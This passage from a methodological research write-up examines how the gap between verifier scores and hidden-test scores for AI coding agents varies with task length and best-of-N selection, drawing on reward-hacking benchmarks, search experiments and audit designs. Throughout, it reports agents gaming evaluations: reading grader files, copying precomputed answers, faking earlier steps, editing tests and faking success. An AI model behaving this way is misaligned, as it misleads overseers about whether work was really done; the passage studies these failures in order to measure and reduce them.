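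Longer tasks are often less thoroughly tested too. In the SpecBench programs, for example, the number of visible tests hardly changed with code size. Suppose an agent meets 99% of the requirements that have a visible test, because it can fix what fails, and 80% of the others. With 50 visible tests for 100 requirements, V is 99%, G is 89.5% and the gap is 9.5 points. With 50 visible tests for 1,000 requirements, G is 81% and the gap is 18 points. The gap nearly doubles even though the agent still meets the same share of each kind of requirement.

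A third confound is that long tasks can offer more shortcuts or make existing ones more attractive. METR (2026) encountered this problem when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. When cheating attempts counted as failures, the model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans about 11.3 hours. When they counted as successes, that length rose to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a wide interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks had no data left. Cheating evidently had a large effect on the results for long tasks, but those tasks also differed from the short ones in content and difficulty.

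Reward hacking doesn't always increase with task size. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and varies the size of the dataset. Judges classified 70.7% of solutions as reward hacking with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. One possible reason is that a model that doesn't use the shortcut can learn little from 100 rows, so the shortcut offers a larger advantage. Dataset size isn't the same as the number of steps, but the result suggests that different ways of making a task bigger shouldn't be treated as equivalent.

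### Chaining subtasks of known difficulty

An experimenter can increase length while keeping difficulty the same by measuring V and G on each subtask alone and then stringing subtasks together. *Marathoner* (2026) builds training tasks this way, joining five randomly chosen software tasks. Each task keeps its own repository and original verifier, so the share of requirements tested doesn't fall as the chain grows.

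The score should be an average over subtasks. Suppose a subtask passes its visible tests 95% of the time and its hidden tests 90% of the time, whatever its position in the chain. The gap per subtask is then 5 percentage points at every task length. If the experimenter instead requires the whole chain to pass, the gap is 5 points for one subtask, 18 for five and 25 for ten, even though the agent's pass rates on each subtask have not changed.

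Adding independent subtasks does not make a task longer under METR's definition. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is different because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones. HORIZON distinguishes two ways of lengthening a task. Breadth extension joins independent tasks, while depth extension inserts further necessary steps into one task, such as extra permission checks or database filters. Each level of HORIZON's task sets contains every task from the level below plus some longer ones. This nesting keeps the type of task the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the added tasks are equally difficult per step.

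Even identical steps may become harder for the agent as a task goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them at each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of errors. To find out why, they rewrote the models' histories. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, so a longer context lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, but not for reasoning models.

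The same manipulation would work for the gap. The experimenter could start the coding agent at subtask 20 with a correct repository and a short history, and compare its gap on that subtask with that of an agent that had worked through the first 19.

### Three other designs

If chaining is impractical, the experimenter can hold the share of checked requirements constant, for example by giving every task visible tests for half of its requirements. In the example with 99% and 80%, the gap would then be 9.5 points at both lengths. Interactions between features are harder to control because ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testing a constant share of the pairs requires far more tests on the long task.

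Another design increases the work needed to solve the task honestly but leaves the weaknesses of the check unchanged. Suppose the checker for a data-processing task never opens the output file. The experimenter can keep that flaw and raise the number of input formats from two to twenty. Cheating takes no more work than before, but the honest solution takes longer. If exploits become more common, it is because of the amount or difficulty of the honest work, since the agent has no new loophole to find.

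An experimenter can vary length without comparing different tasks by cutting one task at several points. In the simple version, one group of agents receives only the first 10 of 40 requirements, another receives all 40, and the experimenter compares the two groups' gaps on the first 10. Zhao's calculation chains had this form, and models made more errors on the first 24 steps when the task continued to step 48. The experimenter can also copy the repository after 10, 20 and 40 requirements within a single long run and grade each batch. Later requirements may be harder, so their order should vary between runs wherever dependencies allow it.

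### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The most direct published study of exploits and task length is Thaman (2026), *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. It has four task families of six steps each: a data pipeline, log forensics, performance optimisation and the reconstruction of damaged datasets. An agent can attempt a step alone or work through a chain, in which later steps need the files that earlier steps produced. In log forensics, for example, the agent finds the time window of an anomaly, extracts the request identifiers inside it, and matches them to stored data. The grader recomputes the earlier results and rejects forged files, even if their format is correct.

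The agents had no network access and at most 15 minutes per task. Fixed rules searched the logs of every run for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files or editing a benchmark script. The most common kind, at 31%, was faking or skipping required earlier work. Manual review confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged ones. That result is still compatible with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is as high as many of the exploit rates.

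| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
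| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

These models are at least a year old. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so the levels in the table are probably out of date. The relationship between exploits and task length may have changed less.

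An exploit rate measures something different from the score gap, V − G. In one log-forensics run, o3 found a file with the precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, where solving the task legitimately takes about eight. This counts as an exploit, but it adds nothing to V − G because the submission was correct. A program that passes the visible checks without cheating but fails the hidden ones adds to V − G and doesn't count as an exploit. The benchmark reports correctness under hidden recomputation, which is a form of G, but no matching V, so the gap can't be calculated from its results. It also involves no search, since each agent makes only one attempt (N = 1).

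### The jump at length 5

Thaman ran chains of one to seven steps. Exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The average rate at five steps was 8.1%.

Thaman attributes the jump to whether the agent can check its own work. In steps 1 to 4 it can, for instance by counting rows or validating a format. Step 5 is the first that the grader judges on hidden data, so an honest agent can't know whether it has succeeded, and a shortcut becomes more tempting. If this is right, the jump has little to do with length, and it should also appear in a two-step chain with an uncheckable second step but not in a chain of ten checkable steps.

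Some details of the benchmark don't fit the explanation well. In the performance family, the grader already uses hidden tests at steps 3 and 4, so the jump should come earlier there, but Thaman reports it at length 5 in all four families. Step 6 is also uncheckable, yet adding it didn't raise the rate. The benchmark also includes chains of small, deterministic tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers. These showed the same general rise with length, at a lower level (2.3% at length 5), and checkability can't explain that rise because the agent can check these tasks at every step.

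The sample is too small to establish whether the exploit rate rises with chain length. Each model attempted five chains per length, so a single exploited chain changes its rate by 20 percentage points. All 13 models together attempted 65 chains per length, so a rate of 8.1% represents about five exploited chains, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 17%. That is only one or two exploited chains in each of the four families, which is weak evidence for a jump in every family. Detecting a real rise from 4% to 8% with 80% power would take about 550 chains at each length.

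### What a constant rate per step would produce

A longer chain offers more opportunities to cheat, so the exploit rate per chain should rise even if length has no effect on the agent. Under the independence model used earlier for errors, with an exploit rate of e per step, a chain of L steps contains at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − e)^L.

The observed 8.1% at length 5 corresponds to e = 1.7%. The other rows follow from that value.

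| Chain length | Expected rate | Expected exploited chains out of 65 | Thaman's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.1 | Low |
| 2 | 3.3% | 2.2 | Low |
| 3 | 4.9% | 3.2 | Moderate rise |
| 4 | 6.5% | 4.2 | Moderate rise |
| 5 | 8.1% | 5.3 | Sharp rise |
| 6 | 9.6% | 6.3 | Level or slightly lower |
| 7 | 11.2% | 7.3 | Level or slightly lower |

Most of the overall rise therefore needs no special explanation. The constant rate adds only one exploited chain between lengths 4 and 5, so a jump there would depart from it, and so would the levelling off afterwards. Thaman's explanation predicts a steeper curve after length 5. Suppose 4% of chains contain an exploit by step 4, and step 5 raises this to 8.1%. If step 6 is as likely to be exploited as step 5, the rate at length 6 should be about 12%.

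The confidence intervals in the table of models fit about 275 observations per model, the total of 240 single steps and 35 chains. If so, the standard exploit rates are mainly rates per step. Applying the formula to each model's rate and averaging the results gives an expected rate of 22% at length 6, or more if the exploits are concentrated in certain steps. The reported rate is around 8%. So although longer chains contained more exploits, agents seem to have cheated less per step in chains than on single steps.

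Clustering could account for part of this. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of games in which they could cheat. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. If the measure is the share of chains with any exploit, a chain with ten exploits counts the same as a chain with one. Agents that fail early may also never reach the later steps. The experimenter should therefore report, for each step, how many chains reached it without an earlier exploit and how many of those had one at that step. Comparing step 5 alone with step 5 at the end of a chain would separate the effect of length from that of checkability, and the benchmark's two modes allow this comparison.

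### More honest work, and fewer shortcuts

The benchmark's harder variants add honest work through 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and stricter formats. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Thaman describes the opportunities for exploits as unchanged, but the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 4.6% to 9.2% on average.

If the exploit rate per tool call were constant, the overall rate would rise to 8.4%, which is close to the observed figure, but the rise is uneven across models. The six models with standard rates below 1% went from 0.5% to 3.0% on average, while a constant rate predicts 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, less than the predicted 25%. Something besides the number of opportunities seems to affect the models that rarely cheat. This agrees with Thaman's view that they start to take shortcuts once honest work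 becomes hard enough.

It is uncertain whether length is the cause, because the harder variants also add decoys and hidden checks. Hidden checks make a task less checkable, which Thaman treats as a cause of exploits when explaining the jump at length 5. Decoys might create new opportunities for exploits, since the benchmark's access policy lists them with cached answers as material an agent could misuse. A cleaner test of length would increase only the amount of data.

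Thaman also tried removing shortcuts while leaving the tasks the same:

| Environment | Exploit rate |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to grading-related files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after), so the agents could usually do the work without the shortcut. The baseline here is higher than the 4.6% average in the table of models, and Thaman doesn't explain the difference.

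These results combine all tasks, so they don't show whether hardening matters more for long chains. An experimenter could find out by running every chain length in both environments and measuring V and G in each. If the gap grows with length only in the baseline environment, shortcuts are the likely cause. If it grows equally in both, the agent's ordinary mistakes or less thorough testing are more likely causes.

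## Varying both at once

To find out whether selection widens the gap more on long tasks than on short ones, an experimenter has to measure the gap for every value of N at every task length, because varying one quantity at a time can't show this.

### The grid

For the coding agent, N could be 1, 4, 16 and 64, and tasks could have 5, 10, 20 and 40 required subtasks, which makes 16 cells. The agent attempts the same tasks at all four values of N. Where possible, each longer task contains a shorter one, so that tasks of different lengths have similar content. The generator, its sampling temperature, the verifier and the gold check stay the same throughout.

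In every cell, including those at N = 1, the verifier also scores the final submission, because V can't be computed from the scores used for per-step selection. This takes one extra verifier call per run.

Limits on time and context can produce a false result in the cells that matter most. Bhandari and colleagues gave every run in their terminal experiments eight hours. Search takes longer, and the smaller of their two agents ran out of time in 2.0% of attempts at N = 1 and 4.4% at N = 8. On long tasks at N = 64, a fixed limit could stop many more runs, and G would fall for a reason unrelated to the verifier. The larger agent ran out of context less often with search, in 4.2% of attempts at N = 1 and 0.1% at N = 8, because selection made its runs shorter. The experimenter should therefore set generous limits, record how each run ended, and decide in advance how unfinished runs count in V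 and G.

### Which cells need fresh runs

With whole-run selection, one pool of finished runs per task is enough to fill all four cells at a given length. The verifier doesn't affect the runs, so the experimenter can score them afterwards and apply the estimator for stored candidates described earlier. The experimenter can also use the same pool to compare verifiers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 runs per task and tested several ranking methods on them. The paper's own method is a tournament, in which a run's rank depends on its opponents. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the tournament in smaller pools, but could store the verdicts on all 190 possible pairs and look them up.

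With per-step selection, an experimenter can't use the complete log of a run at N = 64 to find out what would have happened at N = 4. A search with four candidates would have seen a random four of the 64, so it would have had a one in sixteen chance of including the top-scoring action. Otherwise the agent takes a different action and reaches a situation that the log doesn't contain. After two steps, the chance of still being on the logged path is one in 256. Agents often propose the same command several times, which helps, but even if the choices agreed at half of all steps, only about one 20-step run in a million would match to the end. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mid-Harness* that changing the verifier causes the same problem, so their comparisons needed new runs.

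Fresh runs of a task, one at each of the four values, take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 candidate actions per step, not many more than the 64 needed for a pool of 64 complete runs. The environment has to execute only four runs instead of 64.

What fresh runs can't show is where the rejected actions would have led. Other methods can, with limits of their own:

| Method | What it can measure | Main limit |
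| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh runs | V, G and the gap in each cell | No outcomes for rejected actions |
| Branching from saved states | Outcomes of several actions from the same situation | Effects outside the saved machine |
| Repeating recorded actions | The same, if the environment behaves identically | Slow, and the state may differ |
| Rescoring stored decisions | How different verifiers rank the same candidates | No outcomes under a new choice |

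Branching used to be difficult. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ruled it out for agents that work in Docker containers, because the available tool for saving a running container couldn't reliably restore shared memory or background processes. They also had doubts about replaying the recorded actions, which requires rerunning every compilation and test and can lead to a different state if process timing, the clock or outside services differ.

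Newer systems have made branching practical. The system in *SPROUT* (2026) runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves the whole filesystem and the agent's history after every turn. It forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that also saves running processes. It takes each snapshot while the agent waits for the model's next response, and can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. Snapshots cannot undo actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email.

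An experimenter can measure how good the verifier's choices are at each point of a run by branching. At a few randomly chosen steps of a run at N = 4, the experimenter executes each of the four candidates in its own copy of the machine and lets the agent finish without selection. The pass rate after the chosen action, minus the average over all four, estimates the advantage A(s,a) in Bhandari and colleagues' condition. The expected advantages over all the steps of a run add up to the total gain in pass rate, so the experimenter can see where selection helps and where it does harm.

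Branching can also make the search cheaper. *SWE-Replay* (2026) starts some new attempts from intermediate steps of old ones. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut costs by up to 17.4% and raised the share of resolved issues by up to 3.8%. But attempts that share a beginning aren't independent, so they can't replace independent runs in the estimator for stored candidates.

Rescoring takes the fewest resources of these methods, and Kang and colleagues used it to compare verifiers on 1,355 stored situations. They fine-tuned a small verifier on the judgements of a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the two models' agreement on the best candidate from 38.5% to 57.8%. Agreement was 68.1% in the first four turns of a run and 54.1% in turns 17 to 32. If the small verifier judges worse late in a run, selection should help less on long tasks. But these figures measure agreement with another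 model rather than correctness, and late candidates may be harder to tell apart.

### Selecting every action on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Two agent studies from late 2026 come closest to the crossed experiment. Both vary N under per-step selection and grade the finished work with hidden tests. Neither varies task length by design or reports a verifier score for the submissions, so they measure G at several values of N but not the gap.

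Bhandari and colleagues ran two agents, built on K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion), four times on each of the 89 tasks. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both stronger than the agents. In the table, the outcomes at N = 4 and N = 8 combine both selectors, with ranges where the selectors differ. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few attempts ended in technical errors.

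| Agent | N | Passed | Wrong submission | Out of context | Out of time | Average turns | Output tokens, relative to N = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 69.5 | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 64.9 | 1.0 |
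| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

The two agents improved for different reasons. K2-Horizon got stuck less often but submitted wrong work about as often as before, while Qwen3.6 submitted wrong work less often. K2-Horizon's drop between N = 4 and N = 8 was nine passes out of 712 attempts, well within the noise. Qwen3.6's further gain at N = 8 came entirely from runs with Kimi-K3 as the selector, where passes rose from 189 to 207 out of 356. With DeepSeek as the selector, they went from 187 to 186.

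Wrong submissions are the closest thing to false positives in these data. If every submission counts as V = 1 and every unfinished run as V = 0, the gap is the share of runs that end in a wrong submission. As search widened, this gap stayed near 20 points for K2-Horizon and shrank from 45 to 35 points for Qwen3.6. The measure is crude, because a selector that picks the submit command has only ranked it above the other proposed actions, which is a weaker claim than that the task is solved.

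One failure shows how an early mistake in selection can go uncorrected through the final submission. Qwen3.6 had to merge user data from three files and write a report with the keys "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Without selection, it passed all four times. In a run with eight candidates, the selector, Kimi-K3, picked a script that used the keys "a", "b" and "c" because that candidate also ran its script. Five other candidates had the right keys but didn't run their scripts. The agent later checked the report against its own wrong keys, the check passed, and the selector approved the submission.

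Bhandari and colleagues had a model inspect all 2,300 passing attempts for shortcuts such as editing the tests or downloading the reference solution. It flagged 17 attempts, which made up 0.9% of passes without selection and 0.7% of passes with it. Nine of the flagged attempts were at N = 4 and four were at N = 8. In one of them, the selector itself repeatedly picked actions that led to the benchmark's published solution.

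So cheating doesn't explain the higher pass rates, unless the inspector missed a lot of it. The inspector was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, and might miss the same exploits as that selector. The check also left out failed attempts, which is reasonable for testing whether the passes are genuine. But this means it can't find exploits that fool the selector and fail the hidden tests, and those add to the gap.

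### Different verifiers in Mid-Harness

Kang and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed the verifier. They ran their main agent, the 9-billion-parameter TMAX-9B, three times on each of 98 terminal tasks. A listwise verifier sees all candidates at once and picks the best, a pointwise verifier scores each one separately, and a pairwise verifier compares them two at a time.

| Verifier | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
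| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMAX-9B, listwise | 50.0% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 50.0% | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 50.0% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B fine-tuned on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, pairwise | 50.0% | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 50.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The choice of verifier matters far more here than the choice between four and eight candidates. At N = 8, replacing TMAX-9B with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same listwise format adds 17 points. As a control, Kang and colleagues sampled eight actions and executed the first valid one without verification. This gave 49.7%, so the extra candidates don't help unless a verifier can tell which are better.

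None of the five curves clearly declines, but a small decline would be hard to detect. The 95% interval for the fine-tuned verifier's gain at N = 8 runs from 1.4 to 12.9 points, and no curve changes by more than 3.4 points between N = 4 and N = 8. The verifier's setup also differed slightly between the two values. At N = 4, the pairwise verifier compared every pair of candidates, and the version without fine-tuning was given at most 8,000 characters of history. At N = 8, the verifier compared only some of the pairs, and the cap didn't apply. In a crossed experiment, such a cap would do the most damage on the long tasks.

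The pointwise and pairwise verifiers score the next action on a scale up to 10, so their scores can't supply V.

Zainullina and colleagues' older experiment comes closest to measuring V. They trained a verifier to predict a run's eventual success from its history so far and the proposed action. On 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using the verifier to choose among four actions at every step raised the success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%. The verifier's average values on failed runs also rose, which they call "value hacking". This is consistent with overstatement, but it doesn't prove that the overall gap grew, because selection turned some failures into successes, and the runs that still failed may have been more promising than the failures without selection. The success rate stopped improving at about eight candidates.

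### Realised length is an outcome

Selection cut the number of turns by 40% to 50% for both of Bhandari and colleagues' agents, partly because the selectors tended to choose actions that chain several commands together. A turn at N = 8 therefore contains more work than a turn at N = 1. A different verifier can have the opposite effect. Zainullina and colleagues trained versions of their verifier that discounted later success to different degrees, and runs were longer when the discount was weaker. After reading the runs, they concluded that the weaker discount kept the agent from skipping steps such as testing.

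Sorting runs by the number of steps they took can therefore create a spurious effect. Suppose 100 tasks all take more than 40 steps at N = 1, and half of the runs pass. At N = 8, 80 of the runs finish within 40 steps and 60% of those pass, while the other 20 get stuck, take more than 40 steps, and pass 10% of the time. The overall pass rate is still 50%. But an analyst who compares only runs of more than 40 steps sees it fall from 50% to 10%, and may wrongly conclude that search lowers the pass rate on long tasks.

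Fixing each task's length before the search begins avoids this problem, and Kang and colleagues did something close to this. They grouped tasks by the median number of commands the agent used without selection, and kept the same groups for every other setting. In the longest third or so of tasks, the fine-tuned verifier at N = 8 raised success by 11.1, 5.1 and 14.1 points for agents of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Over all tasks, the gains were 5.1, 7.1 and 5.1 points. The smallest and largest agents therefore gained more on long tasks than overall, while the 9-billion-parameter agent gained most on tasks of medium length.

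The same runs seem to have both defined the groups and served as the baseline, which is a problem if an agent uses more commands when it gets stuck. Some tasks would then have landed in the long group because their baseline runs happened to go badly, and new runs of those tasks would do better on average even without selection. An experimenter who has to measure length this way should use one set of N = 1 runs to form the groups and another as the baseline.

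### The interaction contrast and its sample size

The question of the whole grid comes down to one number:

[gap(64, 40) − gap(1, 40)] − [gap(64, 5) − gap(1, 5)].

The first bracket is how much selection adds to the gap on tasks with 40 subtasks, and the second is how much it adds on tasks with 5. A positive result means selection widens the gap more on long tasks.

However, the contrast can be positive even if the verifier gets no worse as tasks get longer, because it depends on the scale, as the gap itself did for chained subtasks. Suppose that every subtask succeeds 99% of the time, independently, and that selection's only effect is to raise the verifier's estimate for each subtask from 99% to 100%. The contrast is then 28 points if V and G refer to the whole task, and zero if they are averages over subtasks. The experimenter should choose the scale in advance, and preferably report the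 contrast on both.

To estimate the sample size, treat the gap in a single run as 1 if the verifier accepts a wrong submission and 0 otherwise. If the chance of this is one half, the variance is 0.25 per run. The contrast combines four cells, so with n independent runs in each its variance is 4 × 0.25/n, or 1/n. To detect an effect with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 10 points,

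2.8/√n = 0.10, so n = 784.

That is 3,136 runs for four cells. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take four times as many. If only 10% of runs have a gap, the variance falls to 0.09 and 282 runs per cell are enough to detect a 10-point interaction. Detecting a 10-point effect of N at a single length takes 392 runs in each of two cells, a quarter of the 3,136.

Using the same tasks at N = 1 and N = 64 reduces these numbers. If the two runs of a task have a correlation of ρ, each length needs 784 × (1 − ρ) tasks, each run once at both values of N. Kang and colleagues' results give an idea of ρ. They compared settings task by task, and their interval for the pairwise verifier without fine-tuning corresponds to a standard error of 2.8 points. The standard error would be about 4.1 if all 294 runs in each setting were independent, so two runs of the same task must have had a correlation of at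 least about 0.55. At that value, each length needs 353 tasks instead of 784.

The saving could be smaller for the gap, because this correlation is for success and the gap may vary less consistently from task to task. A careful experimenter will also have chosen tasks of similar difficulty, which leaves less variation for pairing to remove.

By the same arithmetic, Kang and colleagues' length groups are too small to establish whether the gains differ between long and short tasks. Each group has about 33 tasks, with three runs per setting. Even with pairing, the researchers could expect to detect a difference only if it were about 19 points or more.

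Only the four corner cells enter the contrast. If the effect of selection changes steadily with each step along both axes, an analysis of all 16 cells needs about 635 runs per cell, or 10,160 in total, to match the precision of 3,136 runs split among the corners. The other cells show how G changes between the corners, for example whether it peaks at N = 16 on the long tasks. An experimenter with a small budget should fill the corners first.

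Running small agents is likely to cost less than getting trustworthy gold labels for long tasks. At the token prices Kang and colleagues assumed, a run with eight candidates and the fine-tuned verifier cost about $0.21, so 3,136 such runs would cost about $650. Raising N to 64 and using longer tasks would increase that considerably, but the labels would probably still cost more.

### Equal N and equal compute

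Two cells with the same N can use very different numbers of tokens. In Kang and colleagues' experiments at N = 8, the listwise verifier generated about 600 tokens per run and the pairwise one about 126,000. Selection can also shorten runs, so token use can grow more slowly than N. When Kimi-K3 selected among eight proposed actions per turn, K2-Horizon generated only 4.6 times as many tokens as it did without selection, because it took half as many turns.

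*Agent-Editing World Model* compared per-step and whole-run selection at equal N with a 9-billion-parameter agent, and both averaged 38.9% over six benchmarks. Per-step selection scored much higher at building code repositories from documentation (42.1% against 32.5%) but lower at finding obscure facts on the web (37.5% against 41.5%). The comparison doesn't match the two methods on compute, so it can't show which uses compute more efficiently.

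Kang and colleagues compared the cost of selecting individual actions with the cost of selecting complete runs. Choosing among eight actions at each step with the fine-tuned verifier gave a 57.1% success rate. Picking the best of five complete runs gave the same rate at about three times the token cost. Combining the two methods, with three complete runs, reached 66.3% and still cost less than picking the best of seven ordinary runs, which reached 59.2%. But the untrained TMAX-9B judged the complete runs, so part of the advantage comes from a better verifier rather than from selecting earlier. The costs also exclude the 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol used for fine-tuning.

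In the crossed experiment, the analyst can make both comparisons from the same runs. Comparing cells at equal N shows how the gap changes when the verifier has more chances to err. For equal compute, the analyst plots V and G against total generator and verifier tokens and reads off the values at, say, 4 and 16 times the tokens used by an N = 1 run *of the same length*. A fixed token budget per task would mix up the effects of N and H again, because it would allow a much narrower search on long tasks than on short ones. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the text it reads.

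## Reading the runs to find out what the gap consists of

The gap V − G measures how much the verifier overrates the work, but not why. Suppose the coding agent submits four patches that all pass the visible tests and fail the gold check. The first detects the visible tests and returns the expected answers. The second fixes only half of the bug, and the visible tests cover only that half. The third handles the inputs in the visible tests but fails on slightly different ones. The fourth is correct, but the gold check requires a function name that nobody specified. All four add the same amount to the gap, but each needs a different fix.

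| Cause | What a reader finds | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate exploit | Code or commands that raise the score without doing the task | Close the weakness in the check |
| Incomplete work | An honest attempt with a fault that no visible test covers | Broader visible tests, or a stronger agent |
| Overfitting to visible checks | Real code that works on the tested inputs and fails on similar ones | More visible cases, replaced regularly |
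| Faulty gold label | Correct work that the gold check rejected | Repair the check and regrade |

Researchers disagree about which hidden-test gaps count as reward hacking, but the choice of remedy depends only on the cause.

An exploit can also leave no gap between the two scores, either because it fools both checks or because the agent solved the task anyway. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved known fixes on SWE-bench Pro, and Rogero explains that an auditing model found this by reviewing 731 runs. A trajectory audit, which means reading the full records of runs, therefore has to include runs on which the two scores agree.

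### Planning the audit

Before the first run, the experimenter has to decide what to log. A useful log includes every action and its output, the state of the files after each step, and the complete output of both the verifier and the ground-truth check. It also includes every candidate the verifier didn't select, with its score. The log should be on a machine the agent can't access.

The categories should also be set before anyone starts reading, because readers can easily invent a category to fit the first few striking runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defined 88 types of mistake and then classified 6,967 mistakes from agents' runs. Ten of the types never occurred. The study separately described mistakes that fitted no type, and this revealed a group of agents that faked success.

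Their results are also a reason to avoid making the categories too fine. Two judging models agreed fairly well on which of ten broad families a mistake belonged to (Cohen's kappa of 0.66) but poorly on its exact type (0.30). For explaining a gap, the four causes and an "unclear" category are probably enough to start with.

Many runs will fit more than one category, so the scheme needs a fixed order of priority. Desai and colleagues used one to explain failures in SWE-Marathon, their benchmark of 20 very long software tasks. GPT-5.5 read 746 failed runs from ten of the tasks. After excluding 141 crashes of the test system and 79 runs with too little evidence, they sorted the other 526:

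| Main reason for failure | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The submitted work was wrong | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent tested its work badly | 21 | 4.0% |

Any run that showed any sign of cheating counted as reward hacking, whatever else had gone wrong. The order of the categories matters because 524 of the 526 runs also showed some weakness in how the agent tested its work. If that category had come first, nearly every run would have gone into it.

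To explain a gap, the reader should first check the gold label, since a correct patch has no fault to explain, and then look for an exploit. If the reader finds suspicious code, the experimenter can remove it and rerun the visible tests. If the patch still passes, that code didn't cause the high score. New tests of the same kind as the visible ones can then distinguish overfitting from incomplete work.

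The selected runs fall into four groups, depending on whether the verifier and the gold check accepted them, and each group needs its own random sample. Runs that only the verifier accepted create the gap. Runs that only the gold check accepted offset part of it, so the gap can understate the verifier's errors. Runs that both accepted may contain exploits that passed both checks, and runs that both rejected may contain failed exploits.

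Reading a sample of rejected candidates as well shows whether selection is responsible for the exploits among the selected runs. If exploits make up 20% of the selected runs but only 2% of all completed runs, selection has made them ten times as common. An equal share in both groups would mean that the agent simply produces them often. This comparison is harder when selection happens at each step, because the rejected actions never ran and a reader can only judge what they would have done.

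The people who read the runs need the same blinding and second readings as the expert graders discussed earlier. They also shouldn't know the model's name or the gold result, because someone who knows that a run failed will usually find some fault in it. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two people located the first mistake in each run. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. A third person settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that were still unresolved. In an audit of a gap, such runs should stay in the sample as "unclear", because they still contribute to V − G.

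### Splitting a gap of 30 points

Suppose a search with N = 64 produces 400 submissions. The verifier accepts 340, and the gold check accepts 220 of those 340 and none of the rest. Then V is 85%, G is 55%, and the 30-point gap consists of the 120 submissions that only the verifier accepted.

The experimenter draws 60 of the 120 submissions at random. The readers find 10 exploits, 26 cases of incomplete work, 14 of overfitting and 10 correct patches that the gold check wrongly rejected. Each of the 60 represents two submissions out of 400, or half a percentage point. Exploits therefore account for 5 points of the gap, incomplete work for 13, overfitting for 7 and faulty labels for 5.

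A second audit at N = 1 shows what selection added to the gap. Suppose the gap at N = 1 is 16 points and the readers go through all 64 submissions that account for it.

| Cause | Gap at N = 1 | Gap at N = 64 | Added by selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate exploit | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
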